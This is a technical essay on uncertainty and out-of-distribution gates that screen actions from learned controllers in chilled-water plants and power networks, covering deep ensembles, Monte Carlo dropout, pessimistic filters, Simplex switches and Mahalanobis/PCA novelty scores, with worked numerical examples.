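# Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Gates on Learned Controllers in Physical Plants

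## What a confidence gate is and the argument for using one

A confidence gate is a runtime check between a learned controller and a physical plant. The plant can be a building's cooling system, a distillation column or a power network, including its equipment, sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and switches). A learned controller chooses actions using a model or policy trained on data. Before an action reaches the equipment, the gate computes a score for how uncertain the controller's models are, or how different the situation is from the training data. If the score is too high, the gate blocks the action or replaces it with a more cautious one.

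Engineers add such gates because a neural network returns an answer for any input, and its answer to a strange input looks just like its answer to an ordinary one. In a plant, that answer becomes a water temperature or a voltage. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, listed a gate of this kind among the safeguards on Google's cooling system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, similarly advises owners of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. It doesn't name confidence gates, and its example of a trigger is output that falls below a performance or safety standard, not uncertainty.

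### One decision in a chilled-water plant

Many large buildings use chilled water for cooling. The water runs through coils, absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns warmer to the chiller plant. There a chiller, which works on the same cycle as a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release the heat by evaporation. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a learned controller called BCOOLER to run two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a mixed-use commercial building.

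Control in a plant like this has layers. The bottom layer is made up of control loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides a control loop into a sensor that measures a physical property, a controller that works out a command from the measurement and a target, and an actuator that carries out the command. The target is called the setpoint. A loop inside a chiller, for example, might hold the water leaving the chiller at a setpoint of 44°F. Low-level control holds setpoints, and supervisory control chooses them. In most chiller plants, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations chooses the setpoints. BCOOLER took over that job and left the low-level loops alone. The split matters for safety because a low-level loop will hold whatever setpoint it is given, even a bad one.

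Every five minutes BCOOLER read 50 values from the plant, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then had about a minute to produce an action, a list of twelve settings including a temperature for each chiller, a flow rate for the condenser water and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, all within limits agreed beforehand. For each one, a model predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.

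The model was an ensemble of ten neural networks. All ten had the same architecture, but each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order, so their predictions differed somewhat, and the spread among them served as the measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER kept a candidate only if, for every constrained measurement with an upper limit *L*,

μ + ασ ≤ *L*

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is a weight that Luo and colleagues set to 1. Suppose that the limit on the supply water is 45°F and that two candidates both have a mean predicted peak of 44.5°F. If the networks differ by 0.2°F on the first candidate, it comes to 44.7°F and stays. If they differ by 0.8°F on the second, it comes to 45.3°F and drops out, although the best guess for both is the same.

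BCOOLER usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for the spread of the energy predictions. In 5% of decisions it explored, rewarding the spread instead of penalising it, but still chose only among candidates that had passed the filter. The chosen settings went to the building management system, the plant's own control software, which ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. If no candidate passed the filter, control went back to the Sequence of Operations.

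BCOOLER searches over actions with a predictive model, while other learned controllers output an action directly. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained one such controller for a simulated local power network. One neural network, the actor, maps the state of the grid to generator outputs, battery charging and switch positions. The actor makes no prediction that a gate could be applied to, so Zhang takes the uncertainty from a second network, the critic, which estimates how well an action will turn out.

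If the gate rejects one of BCOOLER's candidate actions, thousands of others remain, whereas an actor proposes only one action, and something else has to run the plant if that is rejected. But search also tends to favour candidates whose predicted results are too optimistic, because it picks the best of 100,000 predictions, so a penalty on spread is useful even under ordinary conditions. Luo and colleagues chose search partly because they saw no easy way to build a network whose direct outputs would satisfy all the plant's constraints at once (59 on actions and 24 on measurements).

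### A score, a threshold and a fallback

A gate has three parts. Write *s* for the measured state of the plant and *a* for the proposed action. The score *U*(*s*, *a*) is a number that should be high when the models know little about what *a* will do in *s*. The threshold τ is the highest score at which the action may go through. The fallback *b* is what the plant gets otherwise. The rule is then:

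send *a* if *U*(*s*, *a*) ≤ τ; otherwise send *b*.

The score is usually either ensemble disagreement, as in BCOOLER, or a novelty score, which measures how far a state or action lies from the training data. Both are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.

A veto blocks the action and hands control to a fallback, which may be a conventional controller, an optimiser or a human operator. A downgrade replaces the action with a smaller or more cautious one, or holds it until a person approves it. Zhang's gate vetoes the actor's proposal when its epistemic uncertainty passes the threshold, and a conservative optimiser that works from the equations of the power network sets the controls instead. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, also vetoes, but its score is the variance among the actions proposed by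 an ensemble of policies. Its threshold is a quantile of the variances recorded during successful runs, and a backup policy takes over once more than two components of the action show high variance for a sustained period.

BCOOLER fits the definition a little awkwardly because its threshold on the spread varies. Its filter can be rearranged as σ ≤ (*L* − μ)/α, so the threshold is proportional to the predicted margin below the limit. The filter accepts very uncertain predictions far from the limit but almost none close to it, so it should veto fewer harmless actions than a fixed threshold would. However, the rule relies on μ, which comes from the same networks whose reliability is in doubt.

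### Hard limits, shutdown systems and Simplex switches

Plants had automatic protections long before they had learned controllers, and it is easy to take a gate for one of them.

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on the action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as clamping. If a command must lie between −1 and 1, the system replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. BCOOLER could set a chiller only between 40 and 52°F. A fixed limit depends only on the action, so it allows 50°F on the hottest afternoon of the year as well as on a mild night.

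The best-known type of safety shutdown system is the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities use these systems. They are often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a fault there does not disable them too. A shutdown system acts only once danger shows up in a measurement, whatever the cause.

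A Simplex switch comes closer to a gate. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented the design as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. An advanced controller that nobody has been able to verify runs the plant, and a simple, verified baseline controller can take over. The switch between them depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant within all its limits from then on. A plant can be within its limits now and still be in an unrecoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.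 A common switching rule therefore shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the plant could move in one time step, and hands control to the baseline controller as soon as the plant leaves the smaller region.

This means the freedom a Simplex switch gives the advanced controller depends on how tightly engineers can certify the trusted controller's safe region, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A Simplex handover also tends to be more drastic than a gate's veto. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the baseline controller then keeps control permanently, whereas a gate can veto one action and allow the next one five minutes later.

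These mechanisms differ mainly in what they check. A hard limit checks the action, a shutdown system or a Simplex switch checks the condition of the plant, and a gate checks the model's knowledge. Suppose a learned controller proposes 50°F chilled water on an afternoon when the building holds a bigger crowd than any in the training data. The hard limit passes the setting because it is within range. The shutdown system does not act because every measurement is still normal, and the Simplex switch does not act because the plant is nowhere near the edge of its recoverable region. Only the gate can react, and only if the networks disagree about how warm the building will get. If they have all learned the same wrong thing, they will agree, the gate will pass the action, and the other protections will have to deal with the result. *RESETTLE* (2026), which uses disagreement to trigger recovery in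 robots, states that disagreement is a proxy for uncertainty about the decision and does not directly test whether an action is physically possible or will fail.

The boundary is not always clear. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor to the usual Simplex switching rule so that the system can handle physical failures as well as software ones.

### The argument in five premises

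The case for gating is that a learned controller with a gate is safer than the same controller without one, when all the other protections stay as they are. Since a gate changes nothing when it lets an action through, its whole effect on the expected harm *H* of a single decision is:

P(*U* > τ) × ( E[*H*(*b*) | *U* > τ] − E[*H*(*a*) | *U* > τ] )

This is the share of decisions in which the gate intervenes, multiplied by the difference between the average harm from the fallback in those cases and the average harm the blocked actions would have done. The gate improves safety if that difference is negative, meaning that the fallback does less harm on average than the blocked actions would have. Five premises together give a reason to expect this to be true and to remain true.

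1. The score rises where the models lack knowledge. This could fail because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake and agree on it.

2. Lack of knowledge goes with danger. This could fail because an unfamiliar action may be harmless and a familiar one harmful.

3. The fallback is safer than the vetoed action. This could fail because conditions that are strange to the learned controller may be just as strange to the rules or the operator that take over.

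4. The threshold keeps its meaning as the plant changes. This could fail because fouled pipes, new equipment and recalibrated sensors can shift the scores without any matching shift in the danger.

5. Nobody can move the score at will. This could fail because someone who can alter the sensor readings or the training data may be able to make a harmful action look familiar.

The "lack of knowledge" in the first premise covers several situations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes conditions the designers never planned for, conditions they planned for but the training data cover badly, and cases where the data were adequate but the model still failed to learn. A score based on distance from the training data has a fair chance of catching the first two but little chance of catching the third, because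 the model is wrong even though the training data are close by.

The second premise can fail in two ways. The gate can block an unfamiliar action that is harmless. Such a false veto wastes energy or reduces output, and does harm only if the fallback is worse. The gate can also miss a hazard by allowing a familiar action that is harmful. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make a related point about monitors for aircraft landing systems, citing earlier work which found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. In a plant, even an error may not cause harm, since many errors only waste some electricity. The expression above omits missed hazards because they would have occurred without a gate too. They count against the gate if operators come to trust it and loosen the hard limits or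 watch the plant less closely.

The first three premises could all hold when engineers switch the gate on and stop holding later. CISA lists model drift and the manipulation of AI data and models as separate risks. Drift is the slow change of a plant and its sensors away from the conditions in the training data, and engineers can look for it by rechecking the gate's error rate on fresh data. An attacker, however, will search for inputs on which the gate fails, and an error rate measured in ordinary operation puts no limit on how often that search succeeds.

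## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a model does not know

The first premise is that the score rises where the models lack knowledge. When the score is the spread of an ensemble's predictions, whether the premise holds depends on how training produces that spread.

### Why the members agree in some places and not in others

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described the method now called a deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and BCOOLER's ten networks follow it. By default, five copies of one network train separately on the whole dataset and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried an older way of making the networks differ, which gives each one its own random resample of the data. This made the results worse, because each resample contains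 only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Training adjusts a network's weights only to improve its predictions on the training data. The networks in an ensemble start with different weights but end up making nearly the same predictions where data are plentiful. Their initial differences survive where there are no data to correct them.

For example, suppose each copy in an ensemble predicts the change in water temperature as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the change in a chiller's setpoint and *x*₂ is the change in pump flow. If the flow never changed in the training data, *x*₂ was always 0. Training adjusts *w*₁ to the same value in every copy, but *w*₂ doesn't affect any training prediction, so each copy keeps its starting value. If those starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the copies' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2°F for an action with *x*₂ = 2 and zero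 for an action that leaves the flow unchanged.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more weights than data points. In a check with 256 copies, 60 weights and 20 data points, the formula predicted the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9%. The proof partly supports the premise, because the spread appears exactly in the directions that the data leave open. But the size of the spread is proportional to the standard deviation of the starting weights. If the engineer had started the pump weight with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same action would have had a spread of 1°F, with the same data and the same ignorance.

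Real networks aren't linear, and no theorem of this kind covers them in general. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the idea behind ensembles as agreement inside the training data and disagreement outside it, and *SAFE-CHEM* presents the link between disagreement and error as a hypothesis. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that the ensemble method doesn't compare an input with the training data. Engineers have to test whether the members respond differently to an unfamiliar input.

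### Noise in the plant and gaps in the data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output two numbers, a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the noise around it. The training loss for a measured value *y* is, up to a constant,

½ log σₘ² + (*y* − μₘ)² / (2σₘ²).

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a small variance combined with a large error, so the variance settles near the typical squared error. If μ is the average of the *M* means, the variance of the combined prediction is

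(1/*M*) Σ σₘ² + (1/*M*) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The total variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The first term is usually interpreted as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the plant itself, and the second as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) gives the same interpretation.

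Two actions can have the same total for opposite reasons. Suppose four networks predict the peak water temperature, in °F, for each of two invented actions:

| | Predicted means | Noise (standard deviation) each network predicts | Average variance | Variance of means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 43.72, 43.72, 44.28, 44.28 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Action B | 43.04, 43.04, 44.96, 44.96 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

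With action A, the networks nearly agree on the average water temperature and all expect it to fluctuate a lot, perhaps because people come and go in the building. More data won't reduce that fluctuation. With action B, each network expects little fluctuation, but two predict cool water and two predict warm water. Running the plant that way for a few hours would probably show which prediction is right.

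A gate meant to detect missing knowledge should respond only to B, but one meant to keep the water below 45°F should respond to both A and B. Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER's networks on squared error, so the networks output no variances and the spread covers only the second part. Action A would get a margin of 0.28°F. If 44°F is the right average and the noise is normally distributed, the water would still exceed 45°F about 15% of the time. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had compared the two approaches on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that learned variances worked better than the spread of squared-error networks alone.

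The formula doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such estimates, describes a deep ensemble whose members were systematically biased on synthetic data with almost no noise. The average variance was too high and the variance of the means too low. Training with the loss above can't distinguish a network's consistent error from randomness in the plant, since both appear as a gap between prediction and measurement.

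Young gives a purer case. Eight small networks learned from many imagined tasks. In each task, a hidden coin toss that the data never revealed largely decided the outcome at one untested input. Every network learned the best available answer, which was close to 50-50, so they all agreed. Over training, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a unit of information), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. This result applies to networks trained across many tasks, and an ordinary ensemble trained once on one plant's logs is closer to the pump example. Both cases show that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right place. Varying the pump flow for one afternoon could determine *w*₂, whereas ten more years of logs at a fixed flow would add no information about it.

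A coding mistake can also drive the noise estimate to zero. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a released ensemble that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Its loss was the squared error of a random sample from each network's predicted distribution. This loss averages (μ − *y*)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the robot is. On synthetic data with known noise, a network trained with this loss underestimated the noise by a factor of 22. The robot's controller used only the disagreement, so the mistake did not affect it, but a gate on total variance would have lost the noise term without warning.

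### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed, needs only one training run, whereas a five-member ensemble needs five. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally leave all the units on when they use the trained network, but in the Monte Carlo version they keep switching units off at random, run the same input through many times and take the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. The result resembles an ensemble of thinned-out networks that share one set of weights. The gate in Zhang's simulated power network can use either method.

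The size of this spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. In a network with dropout only before the output, let *hᵢ* be the signal from unit *i*, *wᵢ* its weight and *p* the share of units switched off. With the usual rescaling of the remaining units, the variance of the answers is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ (*wᵢhᵢ*)².

Raising the dropout rate *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the spread if the weights stay the same. Retraining at the new rate would change the weights, so the factor would differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible estimate of ignorance has to depend on the data, so the spread is hard to defend as such an estimate if nobody tuned the rate to the data. In their 2016 tests, deep ensembles did as well as Monte Carlo dropout or better.

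### Adding the spread to a limit

BCOOLER's filter keeps a candidate action if μ + ασ ≤ *L*. The rule follows from a limit on risk. Let *Y* be the peak temperature that will actually occur, and suppose that the engineer accepts a probability of at most δ that it goes over *L*. If *Y* is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(*Y* > *L*) = 1 − Φ((*L* − μ)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This is at most δ exactly when (*L* − μ)/σ ≥ α, with α = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). Rearranging gives the filter.

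If the distribution is normal, an action right on the boundary carries a risk of 16% with a multiple of 1 and about 2% with a multiple of 2, so BCOOLER's setting of 1 is fairly mild. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance, guarantees only that the risk is at most 1/(1 + α²) for a multiple of α, or 50% for a multiple of 1.

In an invented example, the limit is 45°F, the spread is multiplied by 1, and there are two possible actions. The first has a predicted peak of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.3°F, so it passes with a total of 44.5°F. The second has a lower predicted peak of 43.8°F, but its spread of 1.5°F brings the total to 45.3°F, so it fails. Under the normal assumption, the first has a 0.4% chance of exceeding the limit and the second a 21% chance.

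These percentages are right only if the spread matches the model's typical error. Singh tested this on the robot, using recordings held out of training. The spread of a five-member ensemble was too small even for predictions one time step ahead. It had to be 2.6 times as large to contain 68% of the errors, as one standard deviation should. For the researchers' released model, the factor was 6.6. In a filter with a multiple of 1, a spread too small by a factor of 2.6 would leave an action on the boundary with a risk of about 35% instead of 16%.

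Predictions 100 steps ahead were worse, with only 4.6% of the errors falling within one standard deviation of the released model's spread. This was partly because the software fed every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, which kept the members from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. BCOOLER avoids this problem by forecasting the peak over the next 15 minutes with a single prediction, but the shortfall at a single step could still affect it.

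Disagreement did much better at ranking errors. Over predictions up to 100 steps ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 for the released model, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlation is high partly because errors grow with every step, but disagreement also ranked errors better than a count of the steps did. Nobody recorded which data the released model had trained on, so Singh repeated the comparison with the step count on held-out recordings, and disagreement again ranked errors better.

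So the result is better for some gates than for others. If the threshold is a percentile of past scores, only the order of the scores matters. The pessimistic filter adds the spread to a temperature, so the spread must be the right number of degrees. An engineer can correct a constant shortfall by raising α, but not one that varies with the situation. Singh tried a separate correction for each prediction length. For the released model this fixed the 68% band, but at 100 steps the band meant to hold 95% of errors held only 84%, because large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. On recordings that the models had not seen, the correction worked in 72 of 180 cases. Singh's results all come from one robot on flat ground, and Singh trained no controller, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

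### Errors that every member shares

The most serious objection to the first premise is that the members may be wrong together. Write the error of member *m* as *c* + *u*ₘ, where *c* is common to all the members and the *u*ₘ are independent with mean zero and variance *v*. On average,

squared error of the ensemble's mean = *c*² + *v*/*M*

squared spread = *v*(1 − 1/*M*).

The common error appears only in the first line. Adding members shrinks *v*/*M* but doesn't change *c*. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out similar algebra for panels of AI judges and concludes that the judges' scores can't reveal a common error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

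In a plant, errors shared by all the networks have ordinary causes. If the crowd is unusually big again and no sensor counts people, the networks might predict an average of 44.0°F with a spread of 0.2°F when the water will reach 45.6°F. The filter computes 44.2°F and lets the action through, and it would do the same with a hundred networks. A badly calibrated sensor has the same effect. So do logs in which some settings rarely changed, which led BCOOLER's early models to ignore their action inputs.

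Many ensembles share more than they have to. The five members of Singh's released ensemble were small output layers on top of one shared network, and 89% of each member's parameters were identical across the ensemble. Singh also trained five completely separate networks. At one step, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied for the ensembles with a shared network and 2.6 times for the separate ones, where the correct ratio is 1. That comparison used only four stretches of recording. On twenty stretches, at 100 steps, separate networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so independence may not explain all of the improvement. BCOOLER's ten networks are separate, like the ones that did better here, but they still share their data, inputs and architecture.

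How much the remaining overlap matters seems to depend on the model. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors for a simulated running animal that shared a fixed image encoder. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 with actions like those of a trained controller, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, with random actions. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

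A gate needs the opposite, because its score matters most on unfamiliar actions. Two other types of model did better in Vakalis's tests, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 across a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Those tests used simulated bodies, which are very different from a chiller plant with 50 sensor readings, so the numbers won't transfer. The correlation still needs to be measured separately for familiar and unfamiliar actions. Measuring it for unfamiliar actions is harder in a plant, because it means trying them on real equipment or trusting a simulator.

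### Keeping the members independent

Some shared error comes from the training method, and engineers can avoid it. A critic, such as the one behind Zhang's gate, usually learns from targets that add the immediate reward to a critic's estimate of later rewards. In an ensemble, engineers can give each critic a target computed from its own estimate, or give all of them one cautious target, such as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

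Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that the shared target can make the final estimate optimistic, even though it sounds safer. Training combines the uncertainties at different states using weights, some of which can be negative. With separate targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, which is never negative. With a shared target, the penalty is the weighted sum of the standard deviations, so negative weights can make it negative. For example, if the weights are 1 and −2 and two independent uncertainties both have a standard deviation of 1, separate targets give a penalty of √(1 + 4), or about 2.2. The shared target gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is a bonus for being uncertain. In 1,000 random simulations of a simple linear model, 221 produced at least one such bonus.

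On simulated mazes, critics with shared targets failed completely, while critics with separate targets beat the best earlier methods. On one of the largest mazes, 64 separate critics scored 73 and four scored 47, against 40 for the best earlier method. On easier locomotion tasks, going from four critics to 64 made no noticeable difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried to save computation with ensembles that share most of their weights, but these failed on the mazes for most settings. BCOOLER doesn't have the target problem because its networks learn from measured energy use and temperatures.

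Another option is a diversity penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows when the ensemble members resemble each other. It can widen the spread of their predictions where there are no data, but the width then depends on the penalty strength someone chooses. The penalty also can't make up for a missing sensor, and forcing members to differ has a drawback, as the resampling experiment in 2016 showed.

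Randomised priors address the arbitrary size of the spread. Each member gets a fixed random function and a trainable part that learns to correct it. The correction cancels the random function near the data but not far from it. In the pump example, this means choosing a plausible range for the flow's effect on the temperature beforehand and drawing the starting values of *w*₂ from that range. Young confirms that the spread then equals the correct Bayesian uncertainty in the linear case. The method needs a sensible range, though, and for a deep network it's hard to translate an engineer's beliefs about a cooling tower into a distribution of random functions.

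### What a search over many actions selects

A search tends to favour over-optimistic predictions, which can weaken a gate considerably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once a policy is optimised against it.

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has an error so attractive that it looks better than every correctly predicted candidate. A random choice would hit such a candidate 0.01% of the time. A search picks one whenever there is at least one among its *n* candidates, and if the errors are independent, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. Now add a gate that catches 90% or 99% of these errors:

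| Candidates | No gate | Gate catches 90% | Gate catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

With 100,000 candidates and a gate that catches nine errors in ten, the controller still chooses a confident error in 63% of decisions. That figure is an overestimate, because similar candidates have similar errors and so are not independent chances. Many attractive errors also concern energy use and would only waste electricity. But energy and safety are connected in a chiller plant. Warmer supply water usually saves chiller energy, so the candidates with the lowest predicted energy use tend to lie right at the temperature limit, where a small optimistic error is enough to let through one that exceeds it.

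The effect doesn't require gross errors. If all the candidates are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normal, the prediction for the best-looking of 100 candidates is too optimistic by 2.5 standard deviations on average, and for the best-looking of 100,000 by about 4.4. For this reason, *GEM* (2026), which also picks from a list of candidates, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's spread from each predicted value. This counters errors that come with disagreement but not errors that all the members share, so shared errors make up a larger fraction of the remaining errors.

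Experiments mostly support this concern and show that ensembles help. In *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026), a planner for a simulated four-legged robot did badly when it relied on the most optimistic member of its ensemble, because it chose plans that scored well under one model but failed under slight errors. Pessimistic scoring did much better. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) compared planning from the same states with a single model and with an average over several. The predicted improvement was smaller with the average, and closer to the improvement measured in the simulator.

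However, a stronger search doesn't always make things worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample candidates. All of them overestimated their results by about 2 to 2.6 points, which was expected because of how the value estimate was trained. The paper found no evidence that the main gradient-based planner exploited the model more than sampling did.

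Frauenknecht and colleagues go beyond penalizing uncertainty and forbid the planner to use the model where epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold. They also add up the uncertainty along each chain of predictions and stop the chain when the total gets too high. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. A related safety filter cut failures during learning by a factor of about 100, compared with methods that only keep the average failure rate below a set limit. These results are the best evidence here that ensemble disagreement can make a learned controller safer. They rest on the assumption that the model is flexible enough to represent the system, and they come from machines that could collect new data where they were uncertain, which a cooling plant has fewer chances to do.

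For a plant, the actions that the search picked are therefore a better test than randomly drawn ones, and the catch rate on random actions is the wrong figure to rely on. The plant's logs record what happened after each action the search picked, so engineers can compare the predicted peak with the measured one and check how often the error exceeded the spread.

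## Novelty scores and distance from the training data

Ensemble disagreement compares models with each other, so it misses errors they share. A novelty score compares the current situation with the training data, so it can be high even when all the models agree. Whether the score satisfies the first premise depends on what it compares and on whether distance from the data corresponds to a lack of knowledge.

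### Three things that can be new

A decision involves a state *s*, an action *a* and the state *s*′ that follows. Any one of them can be unfamiliar while the other two are ordinary, as three cases from a chilled-water plant show.

On the hottest afternoon on record, the cooling load is higher than any in the logs, so the state is new. The controller still proposes 44°F water, as it does on every hot day, and the plant responds as usual.

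On an average weekday at noon, the controller proposes 50°F water. The load is ordinary, and the old rules used that setpoint on mild nights, but the two have never been used together. Separate checks on the load and the setpoint would both pass, so only a score on the pair (*s*, *a*) can detect that the combination is new.

On another average weekday the controller proposes 44°F, the usual setting for that load, but a valve has stuck half open and the water settles at 47°F. The state and action are both familiar, and only the transition from *s* to *s*′ is new.

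Hodge and colleagues use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs alone, where states occur in different proportions but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. With the stuck valve, the inputs look the same but the relation has changed. The difference matters because a gate can score states and actions before it sends anything to the plant, but it can score a transition only after the plant has responded.

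### Distance and density

The most common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. For a list of readings *x*, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ in the training data, its square is

*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

The covariance matrix records how much each sensor varies and which sensors vary together. Suppose that the water entering a chiller's condenser averages 80°F with a standard deviation of 3°F, and that the chiller's power draw averages 300 kW with a standard deviation of 20 kW. Warmer condenser water makes the chiller work harder, so the two tend to rise together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Now the sensors read 84.5°F and 270 kW. Each reading is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable: about 13% of normally distributed readings are at least that far out. But with *z*₁ = 1.5 and *z*₂ = −1.5,

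*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45.

If the readings are jointly normal, 99% of ordinary pairs have a *d*² below 9.2. A power reading of 330 kW instead of 270 kW would have given a *d*² of only 2.4. The score doesn't show whether the cause is a broken power meter, an unusually light load or something else.

If a sensor reading such as pump flow never varied in training, its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. The usual fix is to add a small constant λ to every variance. A flow 2 units from its training value then adds 4/λ to *d*², which is 40 if λ is 0.1 and 4 if λ is 1. The size of the score therefore depends on the choice of λ, much as an ensemble's score depends on its starting weights.

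The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the data form a single ellipse-shaped cloud. A plant with a summer mode and a winter mode has two clouds, and the mean may lie in the empty space between them, so the score would rate a situation that has never occurred as the most familiar of all. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. It is simply

min over *i* of ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖,

the distance to the closest training point, after rescaling the sensors to comparable units. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump *K* of width *h* on each of the *n* training points and adds the bumps up. With *D* sensors,

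*p*(*x*) = (1 / *nhᴰ*) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*),

and the novelty score is −log *p*(*x*). Both handle two clouds well, but need enough data to fill each cloud.

### The charts that process engineers already use

Chemical engineers have monitored plants with scores of this kind for decades. Their standard method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the sensors vary most and keeps only the main ones. Let *P* hold the kept directions, Λ their variances, and *x* the standardised readings. Two charts follow:

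*T*² = *x*ᵀ*P*Λ⁻¹*P*ᵀ*x* and *Q* = ‖*x* − *PP*ᵀ*x*‖².

Hotelling's *T*² is the squared Mahalanobis distance within the kept directions. *Q*, also called the squared prediction error, measures what those directions leave out. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes *T*² as a measure of variation within known operating bounds and *Q* as the indicator for events that break the learned correlations.

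In the chiller example, the main direction is the one in which temperature and power rise together, with a variance of 1.9. The second direction, in which one rises as the other falls, has a variance of only 0.1. If the model keeps just the main direction, the odd pair of 84.5°F and 270 kW gets a *T*² of 0 and a *Q* of 4.5, which is 45 times its usual average. A reading of 92°F and 380 kW, four standard deviations up on both, gets a *T*² of 16.8 and a *Q* of 0. An engineer who watched only one of the charts would miss one of these readings.

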